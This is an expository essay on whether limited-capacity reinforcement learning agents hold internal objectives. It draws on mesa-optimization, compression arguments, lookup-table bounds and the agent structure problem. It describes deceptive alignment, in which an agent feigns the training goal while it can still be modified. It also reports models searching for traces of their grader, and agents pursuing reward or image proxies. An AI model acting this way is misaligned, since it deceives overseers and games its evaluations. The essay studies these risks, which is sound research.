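# Do Bounded Agents Represent Their Objectives? Arguments from Limited Capacity

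## Agents, rewards, observations and limits on capacity

In reinforcement learning, a training procedure runs an agent, scores its behaviour with a number called the reward, and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. An agent trained this way to fill boxes may come to contain a representation of a full box that guides its actions, or it may contain only a large stock of reflexes that happen to leave boxes full. The two kinds of agent can behave alike throughout training but differently later, so researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) care which kind training produces.

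Much of the debate concerns the limits of real agents, which all have finite memory, size and time to act. Some authors infer that an agent short of space will have an internal objective, because a goal and a method of pursuing it take less room than a long list of responses. Others infer that an agent short of time will rely on a proxy, a quantity that is quicker to compute and that correlated with reward in training.

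### A robot, a box and a camera

Suppose a robot arm is beside a box that holds ten blocks. The state of the world at step *t*, written *w*ₜ, includes the number of blocks in the box, the position of the arm, the lighting and whatever else affects what happens next. The robot observes this state only through a camera image *o*ₜ = *g*(*w*ₜ), where *g* is the observation map. It then takes an action *a*ₜ, such as dropping a block or waiting. The history *h*ₜ is the sequence of images and actions so far. A policy π is a rule that turns each history into an action, or into a probability for each action.

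A scale under the box, which the robot cannot read, supplies the reward: *r* = 1 at every step at which the box holds ten blocks and 0 otherwise. The return adds up future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

With γ = 0.9, the return at the start is about 3.9 if the robot's box is full from step 10 onwards, and about 1.4 if it is full only from step 20. The value function *V*(*h*) is a policy's expected return after history *h*, and the action-value function *q*(*h*, *a*) is the expected return after *h* when the next action is *a*. Regret is the gap between a policy's value and the best possible value. The reward depends on the world, while a value function of this kind depends only on what the camera has shown. A full box and a good photograph of a full box held up to the lens give the robot the same image, and only the scale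 can distinguish them.

Formal treatments differ over whether to include *w*ₜ. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) omits it. Its environment is a function from histories and actions to probabilities of the next observation, and its reward is a function of the history. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post that grew out of a 2024 AI Safety Camp project, includes a hidden state so that performance can depend on the world while the policy receives only observations. Modelling the robot requires a hidden state because its scale and camera can give conflicting readings.

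### Training objective and internal objective

The training objective is what the reward measures, here the discounted number of steps at which the box is full. An internal objective is a part of the agent that ranks outcomes and that the agent uses to choose actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls these the base objective and the mesa-objective. It uses the term mesa-objective only when the agent is an optimizer, meaning that the agent searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it runs no such search, even though its designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle.

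Training has no direct grip on an internal objective. For an agent with adjustable parameters θ that plans optimally for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation in two lines:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[*O*_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)].

The training objective appears only in the upper line, where it selects parameters by the behaviour they produce. This selection doesn't favour one internal objective over another if both produce equally good behaviour in training. In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score until the agent encounters a blue door. The same problem arises for the robot with "the box is full" and "the image shows blocks up to the rim".

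The reward signal can also be mistaken for the agent's objective. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as a cleaning agent's routines for recognising and fetching trash. It also predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the signal primarily and for its own sake. These are unproven claims about how training works. If they are right, the robot is unlikely to care about the scale's output. Its internal objective could still be full boxes or full-looking images, or it could have none.

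### What it takes to represent an objective

The claim that an agent represents its objective can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In the weakest sense, an agent represents an objective if an observer can recover it from the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that the observed actions would maximise. Hubinger and colleagues call the result the behavioural objective, and point out that arguably everything has one. For a brick, it could be the function that gives 1 if the brick does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. Behaviour can also mislead, since a system with other goals may act as intended when doing so serves them. Partly for this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supplements behavioural tests with measurements of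 internal activity.

A stronger claim is that the objective, or the fact it depends on, can be decoded from internal activity. To test this, a researcher records the activations of the robot's network and trains a probe, a small second program, to predict from them whether the box is full. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that the word "representation" tends to conflate: an internal state may carry information, carry it in a usable format, and affect what the system does. For instance, the retina's output carries information about the identity of objects, but a simple linear decoder cannot extract it. Whether information is usable depends on the decoder, just as reading an encrypted file depends on having the key.

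Successfully decoding information from an agent does not show that the agent uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the information affected behaviour.

The strongest claim is that the agent uses the representation to choose actions. To test this, a researcher must intervene by altering the activity that encodes "full" and watching whether the robot stops dropping blocks. Hu and colleagues urge care even with interventions. When researchers disable attention heads (components that move information between positions in a language model), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that a component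 does nothing. If the effect is strong, the component matters, but its role is still unknown.

The last point matters most for objectives. Suppose the robot does stop when the experimenter switches the "full" activity on. The robot then uses a fact about the box, but the fact may serve only as a trigger for stopping. It is part of an internal objective only if the robot uses it to rank outcomes. A better test would change which outcome scores highest, say from a full box to a half-full one, and check whether the robot's whole course of action changes to reach the new target, including in situations where no ready-made reflex could help.

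### Internalising an objective and modelling it

An agent can also represent the training objective, and use that representation, while having a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalisation, in which the agent's own objective moves towards the training objective until the two agree robustly, from modelling, in which the agent learns the training objective as a fact about the world. Internalisation happens through parameter updates. Modelling can draw on the agent's inputs, as when the robot's camera picks up a manual that explains the scale, but it can also result from parameter updates, which can instil a belief about which tasks are likely without changing what the agent pursues.

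Hubinger and colleagues use a toy case of what they call deceptive alignment to show how an agent's model of the training objective can guide its actions without being its goal. An agent on a three-by-three grid plays five episodes. Training scores it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two episodes, and if the agent has gone to B, it will pursue A from then on. An agent that knows all this will reach B only once if it goes there in the first episode, but three times if it goes to A in the first two. During those two episodes it needs an accurate representation of the training objective, and an intervention on that representation would change its behaviour.

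Some current language models reason about how they are being scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finds that, across successive training stages of models in the lineage of OpenAI's o3, reasoning about what an evaluation might be probing becomes more frequent from early to late reinforcement learning. In its tests of reward-seeking, where the models could run commands, they searched for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of samples. The paper does not treat the written reasoning as the cause of the actions. The reasoning is therefore evidence that these systems model how they are scored, but it leaves open what their own objectives are, if they have any.

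### Why an unlimited class of agents settles nothing

If the robot has finitely many possible actions and images and runs for *T* steps, there are finitely many histories, so any policy can be written as a lookup table that lists an action for each history. The table for a robot that plans how to fill the box behaves exactly as the planner does, in every environment, for all *T* steps, but it contains no ranking of outcomes. Any premise about behaviour that is true of the planner is therefore also true of the table, even a demanding one such as zero regret or success in a thousand different rooms. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model which learns a separate output for each input will never be a mesa-optimizer.

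The table can just as easily be wrapped in a program that considers each possible action, scores it 1 if the table lists it and 0 if not, and picks the action with the highest score. This agent ranks options and acts on the ranking, though its objective is as trivial as the brick's. So if the agent class (the set of policies an argument allows) has no limit, behaviour alone can't establish whether an agent has an internal objective.

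Requiring good performance in a wider range of environments does not rule out lookup tables. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* considers this requirement, under which a given table may fail because it lacks the rows it needs, but an unlimited class of policies also contains a larger table with those rows filled in. Because the number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the history, the post's main proposal is to cap the description length of the policies. The cap must be loose enough to allow at least one policy that performs well. The hoped-for result is a theorem that gives a minimum degree of agent structure as a function of the cap, the performance and the running time, but the post does not yet have one.

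### Kinds of limit

In the notation of Abel and colleagues, the designer's problem is to find the agent λ in a class Λ with the highest performance *v*(λ, *e*) in an environment *e*. A capacity bound shrinks Λ. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) credits Russell and Subramanian (1994) with posing the design of a bounded agent as a constrained optimization problem.

Abel and colleagues define a bounded agent by four things: a finite set *S* of internal states, a starting state *s*₀, an update function *u* and a policy π. At each step

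*s*ₜ = *u*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), and the agent draws its action from π(· | *s*ₜ).

The internal state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as its weights and learning machinery. The size of the agent is the number of states in *S*. Suppose the robot's camera shows the gripper but never the box, and every drop succeeds. To drop ten blocks and then stop, the robot must keep a count from 0 to 10, which takes eleven states, or about 3.5 bits. If the camera points into the box instead, two states are enough.

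Finiteness by itself buys very little, however. If every history of up to *T* steps counts as an internal state, the lookup table satisfies the definition. An argument needs an actual number, and it needs to say what the number counts. At least five quantities are in use:

- A limit on description length, the bits in the shortest program for a policy in a fixed language, rules out behaviour that no short program can generate and, applied to the program as written, rules out large literal tables.
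- A limit on circuit size, the number of elementary operations wired together to compute an action, rules out long computations as well as long lists, because each step of the computation needs its own gates.
- A limit on memory states rules out policies that must tell apart more pasts than the agent has states.
- A limit on running time, or on depth (the number of operations that must follow one another), rules out lengthy search between an observation and the action, along with any slow procedure for working out the state of the box from a hard-to-invert image.
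- A limit on information rate, the bits per step by which actions may depend on observations, rules out policies that respond reliably to many fine distinctions in what the agent observes.

In the standard mathematical form of the information limit, actions may carry at most *C* bits about observations. The best policy then chooses action *a* on observing *o* with probability proportional to *p*(*a*)·exp(β*q*(*o*, *a*)), where *p*(*a*) is how often the agent takes *a* overall and β rises with *C*. At *C* = 0 the robot acts the same way whatever the camera shows. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats both bounded consumers and capacity-limited learners as channels of this sort, which approach a perfect maximiser as capacity grows. The limit does not restrict how much computation goes into each of the few bits that get through.

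A limit on internal memory may also constrain an agent less than it seems to, because the agent can leave marks in its surroundings. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple learners to find a goal on a grid. A learner with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path, even though the smaller learner also had a smaller field of view. A robot that could chalk a stroke on the floor for each block would not need its eleven states.

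The word "bounded" can be misleading, because *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses it for a guarantee about performance rather than a limit on capacity. A bounded agent there is one whose failure rate stays within a set margin of the optimum for goals up to a certain depth, and an agent of any size can meet that standard.

The choice of limit matters most when a short program is slow and a fast one is long. A robot with four actions that plans by trying every sequence twenty steps ahead has to examine about 1.1 trillion sequences, yet its code fits on a page. A table of its answers is enormous but takes only one lookup to consult. A cap on description length allows the planner but excludes the table, while a cap on running time can do the reverse. A cap on circuit size works like one on running time here, because a circuit unrolled from a slow program has at least as many gates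 as the program has unavoidable steps. The same planner can therefore be small when measured as a program and large when measured as a circuit.

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that penalising description length favours agents that search internally, while penalising running time disfavours them. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they label this speculative. Neural networks face several of these limits at once. A feed-forward network may have billions of weights but can perform only as many successive steps per action as it has layers. A recurrent network can carry intermediate results from one time step to the next, so it can spread a longer computation over several time steps.

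## The view that a limit on size favours an internal objective

### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure towards short policies also favours internal objectives. They start from the premise that some tasks demand complex behaviour, because the right action differs across a great many situations. Training generally favours less complex policies, so it tends to produce a short one among those that score equally well. A short policy can still behave in complex ways if it exploits general features of the task instead of memorising an output for each input. An agent can do this through search, storing a method for finding good actions and a standard for judging them, then working out the details in each situation. Search in their sense requires an explicitly represented objective.

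The second step is an empirical claim about training. The others concern which policies are short, and they can stand or fall separately.

The paper describes an agent that receives a maze as input and must output a path through it. Suppose the path passes 50,000 junctions with two exits each. Memorising the path takes 50,000 bits, one per junction, while a general path-finding routine takes a few hundred characters whatever the size of the maze. A training procedure that selected for short programs might therefore produce an agent that can solve every maze, even if it trained on only one. The routine saves space only if the agent can see the maze, because storing the map as well would cancel the saving.

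Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where situations differ in detail but share high-level features. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, and one strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works well in all of them. Search has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. A classifier trained on random labels has no shared features to exploit, so it probably can't be compressed at all.

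A companion argument in the same paper concerns the effort that training has to spend. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training has *P* bits available. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building an agent that does *x* bits of search whenever it acts, and it spreads the rest over *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a policy of its own. Every situation then receives

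(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. One more bit of search is worth buying as long as its cost to training, *f*′(*x*), is below *N*. If *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best *x* is 10 for *N* = 20. For *N* = 200 it is 100, and training then spends everything on search and nothing on ready-made responses.

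Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. An important one here is that no two situations share any part of a good policy, so training can produce only search or *N* separate sets of responses. The model leaves out general rules that work in many situations without any search.

### A count for twenty steps

A small case gives a sense of the quantities. Suppose the box-filling robot has a simple sensor instead of a camera, which reports 1 if the last block landed in the box and 0 otherwise. The robot has two actions, drop and wait, and runs for 20 steps. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of *k* observations, so the number of histories with between one and 20 observations is

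2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150.

The robot's past actions don't add to this number, because a deterministic policy fixes them once the observations are given. A table that lists a one-bit action for each history, in a standard order, therefore takes about 2.1 million bits, or 260 kilobytes. Each further step doubles the table's size, so at 40 steps it takes about 2.2 trillion bits.

The alternative is a program with three parts. Its world model is a count of the blocks in the box and a rule that a dropped block lands inside with probability, say, 0.8. Its objective gives 1 for each step at which the count is ten and 0 otherwise. Its planner uses the model to simulate every possible course of events and picks the action with the highest expected total. If the program fits on a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, it takes 24,000 bits, about 1/87 the size of the table. Extending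 the run from 20 steps to 40 means changing one number in the code. The table is smaller only for runs of up to 13 steps.

There are 2 to the power 2,097,150 different tables of this size, but fewer than 2 to the power 24,001 programs of 24,000 bits or less, so nearly all the tables describe behaviour that no page-long program could generate. The robot's table is an exception because good behaviour in its task follows from a few facts about blocks and boxes.

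### How small a lookup table can get

A defender of tables could reply that tables can be compressed too. Alfred Harwood worked out by how much in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation, however compact, of every input-output pair and searches the list for the pair that matches its input.

Suppose the table has *m* entries, half of them inputs and half outputs, and that entry *i* occurs *nᵢ* times. Each distinct entry gets a codeword of *lᵢ* bits. For the program to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, the lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−*lᵢ*) ≤ 1, which prevents all the codewords from being short at once. Minimising the total length under this constraint gives *lᵢ* = log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*), so frequent entries get short codewords, and the table takes at least

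*L*_min = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) = *m*·*H*(*P*) bits,

where *H*(*P*) is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to specify one. The code that does the searching and decoding comes on top.

Harwood's example is a black box that contains a program of a million bits and seems to append a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a table with 63,000 entries needs about a million bits. Roughly 31,500 correct answers therefore rule out a lookup table, but the box might still compute a different function from the intended one that happens to agree with it on the tested inputs.

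A table's minimum size depends on how tables are defined. For the 20-step robot, the formula gives about 50 million bits if the robot drops a block in half of the histories, far more than the 2.1 million counted above. The figures differ because Harwood's tables store every input, whereas a table in a standard order identifies each history by the position of its row. The minimum for a table in a standard order is the information in its column of actions. If the table encodes each action separately, that column also grows in proportion to the number of rows, provided that neither action becomes rare. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but an agent with only two actions has to pass many more tests before its size rules out a table.

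Harwood calls his result a very weak selection theorem. A selection theorem lets us infer something about a system's structure from the fact that it passed a behavioural test, and Harwood's rules out only one structure.

### The agent structure problem

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, would like to prove the stronger result that whatever behaves enough like an agent is also built like one. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether this is true. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture", and LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, last edited in March 2026, still presents it as a question.

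John Wentworth stated the idea more precisely in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He hopes for a theorem showing that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, then it very probably has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for instance, the model grows. He includes the probability mainly to allow compression arguments. He defines a search process as a largely self-contained part that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of possible goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. It can do this by trying every action, but it doesn't have to. Proving only that the system behaves *as if* it had these parts would not count, which rules out the standard coherence theorems.

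Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* supplies notation for a theorem of this type. It starts with a class of environments and a class of policies, and runs each policy in every environment for *t* steps. A performance measure then scores what happened to the world across all these runs. The environments have to be varied, because a simple class rewards simple tricks. In mazes without loops, for instance, an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall will always find the exit. A filter keeps the policies that are both good and short:

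POL(*t*, δ, *n*) is the set of policies that come within δ of ideal performance after *t* steps and have a description length of at most *n*.

The last ingredient is a function struct(π), which gives the degree of agent structure in a policy on a scale from 0 to 1. Altair's working hypothesis is that agent structure consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. An ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. He hopes to find a function ε for which

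struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*) for every policy π in POL(*t*, δ, *n*),

and for which ε falls to zero, at any fixed *n*, as the running time grows and performance approaches the ideal. Informal arguments about how likely training is to produce scheming or goal-directed systems often rest on counting the possible policies of each kind, and Altair wants to put such counts on a formal footing.

As Altair says, this isn't yet a conjecture. Most of the objects have a type (struct, for example, takes a policy and returns a number) but no definition, so there is no statement to prove or refute. The inequality holds trivially if ε is always 1. Altair also allows that some policies may perform perfectly with no agent structure, or that agent structure may be formally undecidable, and he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. Wentworth holds that a disproof would have to cover every plausible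 way of making the claim precise, while a proof needs only one.

A proof might also show less about objectives than it seems to. The representation of values is only one of three components, so an intermediate score such as 0.6 might come entirely from a good world model and a planner. Whether a high score implied an internal objective would depend on how someone eventually defined struct.

### A theorem about finite automata

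Winter Cross, a mathematician who works with Dovetail, has proved a theorem of the general kind Altair is looking for, but for a much more modest structure. Cross builds on *General agents contain world models*, in which a policy maps a history and a goal to an action. That paper treats the policy as a black box, whereas Cross assumes it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of internal states. The machine reads an encoding of the history and goal one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, and then outputs the action attached to the state where it stops.

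The environments form an infinite sequence, each containing the one before, and the sets of goals grow with them. A policy's performance in the *k*th environment is the sum of its chances of success over all combinations of goal and starting state in that environment. Cross asks how fast this sum grows with *k*.

For a lookup table the answer is discouraging. The table has finitely many rows, plus a default action for any input that it does not list. Its rows can mention only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state, say *C* of them. In all the others the policy takes the default action from beginning to end. Hence

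performance of the table ≤ *C* + performance of the constant policy that always takes the default action.

Since *C* stays the same while the environments grow, the table's performance cannot outgrow that of the constant policy.

A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy can't be a lookup table in this sense, so at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. (If only one were, a finite table could list the exceptions and use that action as the default.) A finite automaton can send infinitely many inputs to the same action only by going round a loop of states. An automaton that implements the policy must therefore contain at least two distinct "classifying cycles", one for each of the two actions. "Distinct" has to mean that they lead to different actions, because a single loop that passes through a drop state and a wait state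 can supply both.

Cross's theorem does not need a specific cap on the number of states. A large enough table can succeed in any fixed set of environments, but switching to a larger table does not help against the theorem, because Cross fixes the policy before letting the environments grow.

The structure the theorem guarantees is very far from an objective. An automaton that drops a block if the last symbol was 0 and waits if it was 1 has two classifying cycles, but it doesn't predict, search or rank outcomes. The cycles show that a policy exploits some pattern shared by infinitely many inputs. Cross says much more would be needed before calling the policy an agent, and suggests extending the result to Turing machines or assuming more about the environments. In theorems that do establish richer structure, including those in *General agents contain world models* and Nayebi's *What Capable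 Agents Must Know* (2026), that structure consists of predictive models and memory.

### From a short policy to an objective

The earlier comparison between a table and a planner left out a third program, which counts the 1s, drops a block while the count is below ten, and then waits. This program fits on one line of perhaps 500 bits, about a fiftieth of the planner's length, and fills the box just as well. It contains a number that the designer would recognise as the target, but it doesn't compare outcomes. A training procedure that really selected the shortest successful policy would choose this counter over the planner.

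The planner becomes shorter relative to the counter as the task becomes more varied. If the robot must also cope with boxes of different sizes, blocks that break, and a second arm that sometimes takes blocks away, each complication may add several rules to the counter but only one new fact to the planner's world model. At some point the planner becomes the shorter program. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect such a point but do not say where it lies for any given task. It also depends on the language used to measure length, since in a language with a built-in planning routine the planner would become shorter after far fewer complications. The compression argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that faces thousands of unfamiliar problems than for one that fills boxes.

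Many short programs also combine calculation with stored answers. In the discussion under his post, Harwood considers a program that squares the last digit of a number by computing the remainder on division by ten and looking up its square in a ten-row table. He counts this as really computing the function, because a program of fixed length handles every input. An agent might similarly reduce its observations to a few features and look up a stored action for each combination. It would be too small to store a pure table, but it would still have no objective. One commenter objects that almost all real programs are such mixtures, and that knowing which algorithm a program uses is nearly always more informative than knowing that it isn't a table.

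A program that searches may still have no separate part for its goal. Wentworth's search process accepts many different goals, but an agent trained for a single goal doesn't need that flexibility. Its planner could have the test "ten blocks?" written into a loop. The test would still count as an internal objective, since changing it would redirect the robot, but further compression might merge it with the surrounding code until no single part ranked the plans. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The shortest objective may also differ from the training objective. If "blocks up to the rim of the image" takes fewer bits to express than "ten blocks in the box" and scores equally well in training, a cap on description length favours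 the objective about the image.

A cap on description length doesn't limit running time, so it also allows the page-long planner in its slowest form, which works through every possible course of events before its first move. With a few extra lines, the planner could store the best action for each combination of block count and steps remaining, of which there are only a few hundred. This works because a block count summarises the world so briefly, and a robot planning directly over camera images would have no equally short list of cases. Programmers often make the opposite trade. *GAZP vs. GLUT* points out that they usually build large tables to save computation at run time, for example by storing all 10,000 products of two numbers from 1 to 100.

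An agent with unlimited time also need not keep its parts separate. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes an agent that never settles on a model of the world. It starts with a plan and repeatedly samples several candidate models, adjusting the plan slightly for each one and giving more weight to models that fit its data better. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first builds a model and then searches, though generally with more computation, and its memory never contains a model that represents its overall beliefs. It still needs a standard for what counts as an improvement to the plan, so the objective is easier to find than the world model in this example. Flint thinks it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version of such an agent must separate modelling from planning. A proof would have to account for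 running time, which a limit on description length does not restrict.

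## The view that limited agents do better with substitutes for the objective

### The cost of planning

The short programs that the compression argument favours tend to be slow, so a limit on running time counts against them. Even if it checks a billion sequences a second, the robot that tries all 1.1 trillion twenty-step sequences needs 18 minutes to choose one action. A robot with the stored response "if there is a block in the gripper and the box isn't full, drop it" acts at once, and will have collected a lot of reward before the planner makes its first move.

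The same reasoning applies to any agent with limited time in a rich environment. Comparing all the actions takes so long that the agent will mostly act on habits that were associated with high reward in the past. The slow search is done once, during training, and the agent then reuses the results, which is known as amortisation. Even an agent that had fully internalised the training objective would consult it only now and then, much as people plan a journey but not each footstep. Heavy use of stored responses is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no internal objective.

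A limited agent can also keep planning but aim for a goal it can reach sooner. Suppose the robot can only drop a block or wait, every drop succeeds, and it looks three steps ahead. It is rewarded only when the box holds ten blocks, so until the box holds seven, every three-step plan scores zero and the robot picks at random. On average it takes 14 steps to get seven blocks in and then three more to finish. If its objective is instead "one point for every block in the box", it finishes in ten steps, even if it looks only one step ahead. The substitute works because each added block brings the robot closer to filling the box. If the robot sometimes had to remove a badly placed block to make room, the substitute would penalise that necessary move.

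### Hunger in place of fitness

The standard example of such substitutes comes from evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, both directly and through its relatives. People choose meals because they are hungry and like sweet and fatty food, not by estimating that number. They also grow attached to their children. These drives respond to what a body can detect now, while a meal's effect on the number of one's descendants takes generations to appear. The taste for rich food increased fitness when calories were scarce, but it contributes to obesity now that such food is cheap.

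The example is weaker evidence for the argument from limited time than it seems, because it has another possible explanation. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have given them a desire for it, however long they had to think. If that is the reason, an agent that did have a concept of what its training rewards might come to pursue it directly. If the reason is instead the amount of computation required, having the concept would make much less difference.

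### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turned the idea into a design problem. The designer cares about one reward but may build an agent that maximises another. Let *G*(*R*, θ) be an agent with internal reward *R* and other settings θ, such as how far ahead it plans, and let *F*(*h*) be the designer's return from a history *h*. The best internal reward is then

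*R** = arg max over *R* of E[*F*(*h*)], where *h* comes from running *G*(*R*, θ) in the environment.

They call this a meta-optimization problem, and later work calls it the optimal reward problem. Its two levels are like those of base and mesa-objectives, except that here a designer deliberately chooses the inner objective.

The best internal reward can't do worse than the designer's reward, because the designer's reward is one of the candidates. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that it does strictly better in many environments when the agent is limited, and that this advantage disappears without limits, because an unlimited agent can already maximise the designer's return.

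In their first experiment, a simulated bird moves around a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird sees the whole grid, estimates from experience how its actions work, and plans *d* steps ahead with

*Q*_d(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)·[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ max over *a*′ of *Q*_{d−1}(*s*′, *a*′)], where *Q*₀ = 0.

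The sum runs over possible next states *s*′, and *T* is the bird's estimate of their probabilities. From the worst positions, the bird must look eight steps ahead to find any reward. If *d* is less than eight, the bird finds no reward from those positions and, like the three-step robot, moves at random until it comes close enough to the worm.

The internal rewards on offer had two terms:

*R* = β₁·(1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂·(1 − 1/*c*),

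where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this place. The second term is zero for an action that the bird has just taken and close to 1 for one it has long neglected, so it encourages a systematic search. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best weights at each planning depth by simulating the bird and counting worms. At depth 0 every reward produces random movement, and from depth 8 nothing beats the designer's own reward. In between, the best internal reward brought large gains. In some cases the bird did at least as well as one that had the designer's reward and planned two steps further. For a planner that tried every sequence of the bird's five actions, two more steps would mean 25 times as many sequences.

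Three further experiments gave the bird unlimited look-ahead but limited what it could perceive, remember or model. In the first, it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had checked. In the second, it couldn't tell apart two squares inside a dark room. In the third, a fan blew it back from the direct route, an effect its model of the world could not represent. In the dark-room and fan experiments, the internal reward included a penalty for places where the bird's predictions were poor and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. The table gives the average number of worms per step.

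| World | Random movement | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm keeps track of which places it has checked, and those for the dark room and the fan take the long way round the trouble spot. With the designer's reward, the bird that couldn't see its worm ate about one every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. The best weights for it were 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on neglected actions. In the dark room, the bird with the designer's reward repeatedly entered and left on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. With a penalty for poor predictions, it went round the room instead. The rewards for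 the dark room and the fan also worked well when Sorg and colleagues swapped them, so they were not simply tuned to one layout.

The last experiment by Sorg and colleagues bears on whether a designer could get the same gains by tuning the agent's other settings. It used a standard test in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. The agent estimated the value of each action from experience, without planning, and the experimenters varied how finely it divided up the arm's positions and speeds. A reward based on the height of the tip worked better than one based on the number of steps at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points a better reward helped more than a better resolution.

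All these agents have an internal objective, because Sorg and colleagues built each one to maximise a reward. A bird with the best weights ranks outcomes by both worms and neglected actions. The results therefore undermine the step from "this limited agent performs well" to "this agent pursues the training objective", but they don't show that limited agents lack objectives. They also don't show that ordinary training would find such rewards, because the search covered only two or three weights at a time, on features that the researchers had picked to suit each limit. A substitute that suits one limit may also hurt performance once the limit is removed. At depth 8 the designer's reward is already optimal, so a bird that still strongly favoured neglected actions could at best do as well as one using the designer's reward.

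### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner reached a related conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) without relying on a shortage of time. A note from 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly and uses no model of the environment. In the simplest method of this kind, called REINFORCE, the parameters change after an action by

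Δθ = α·*G*·∇ log π_θ(*a* | *h*),

where α is a step size and *G* is the return that followed the action. Reward enters only as a multiplier that makes the action more or less likely in similar situations. The policy need not receive it as an input or contain anything that stands for it.

Turner argues against the expectation that such training will produce "reward optimizers", agents that reliably prefer reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. A robot of this kind would press down on the scale under an empty box, and would stop trying to fill the box if someone unplugged the scale. A robot that simply wanted full boxes would have internalised the training objective, but it would not be a reward optimizer.

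One objection is that training selects for high reward, and so for agents that want reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always goes with it, such as full boxes or full-looking images. Evolution selected for fitness but did not produce fitness maximisers. An early agent might happen to think "this will bring reward" and have that thought reinforced, but an agent that works in a blue room might just as well think about keeping the walls blue, and nobody expects it to end up valuing blue walls.

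Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it, until even distant ones reflect it. If a drug on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there to take it. Turner replies that no real agent explores thoroughly enough to learn such a policy, since one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

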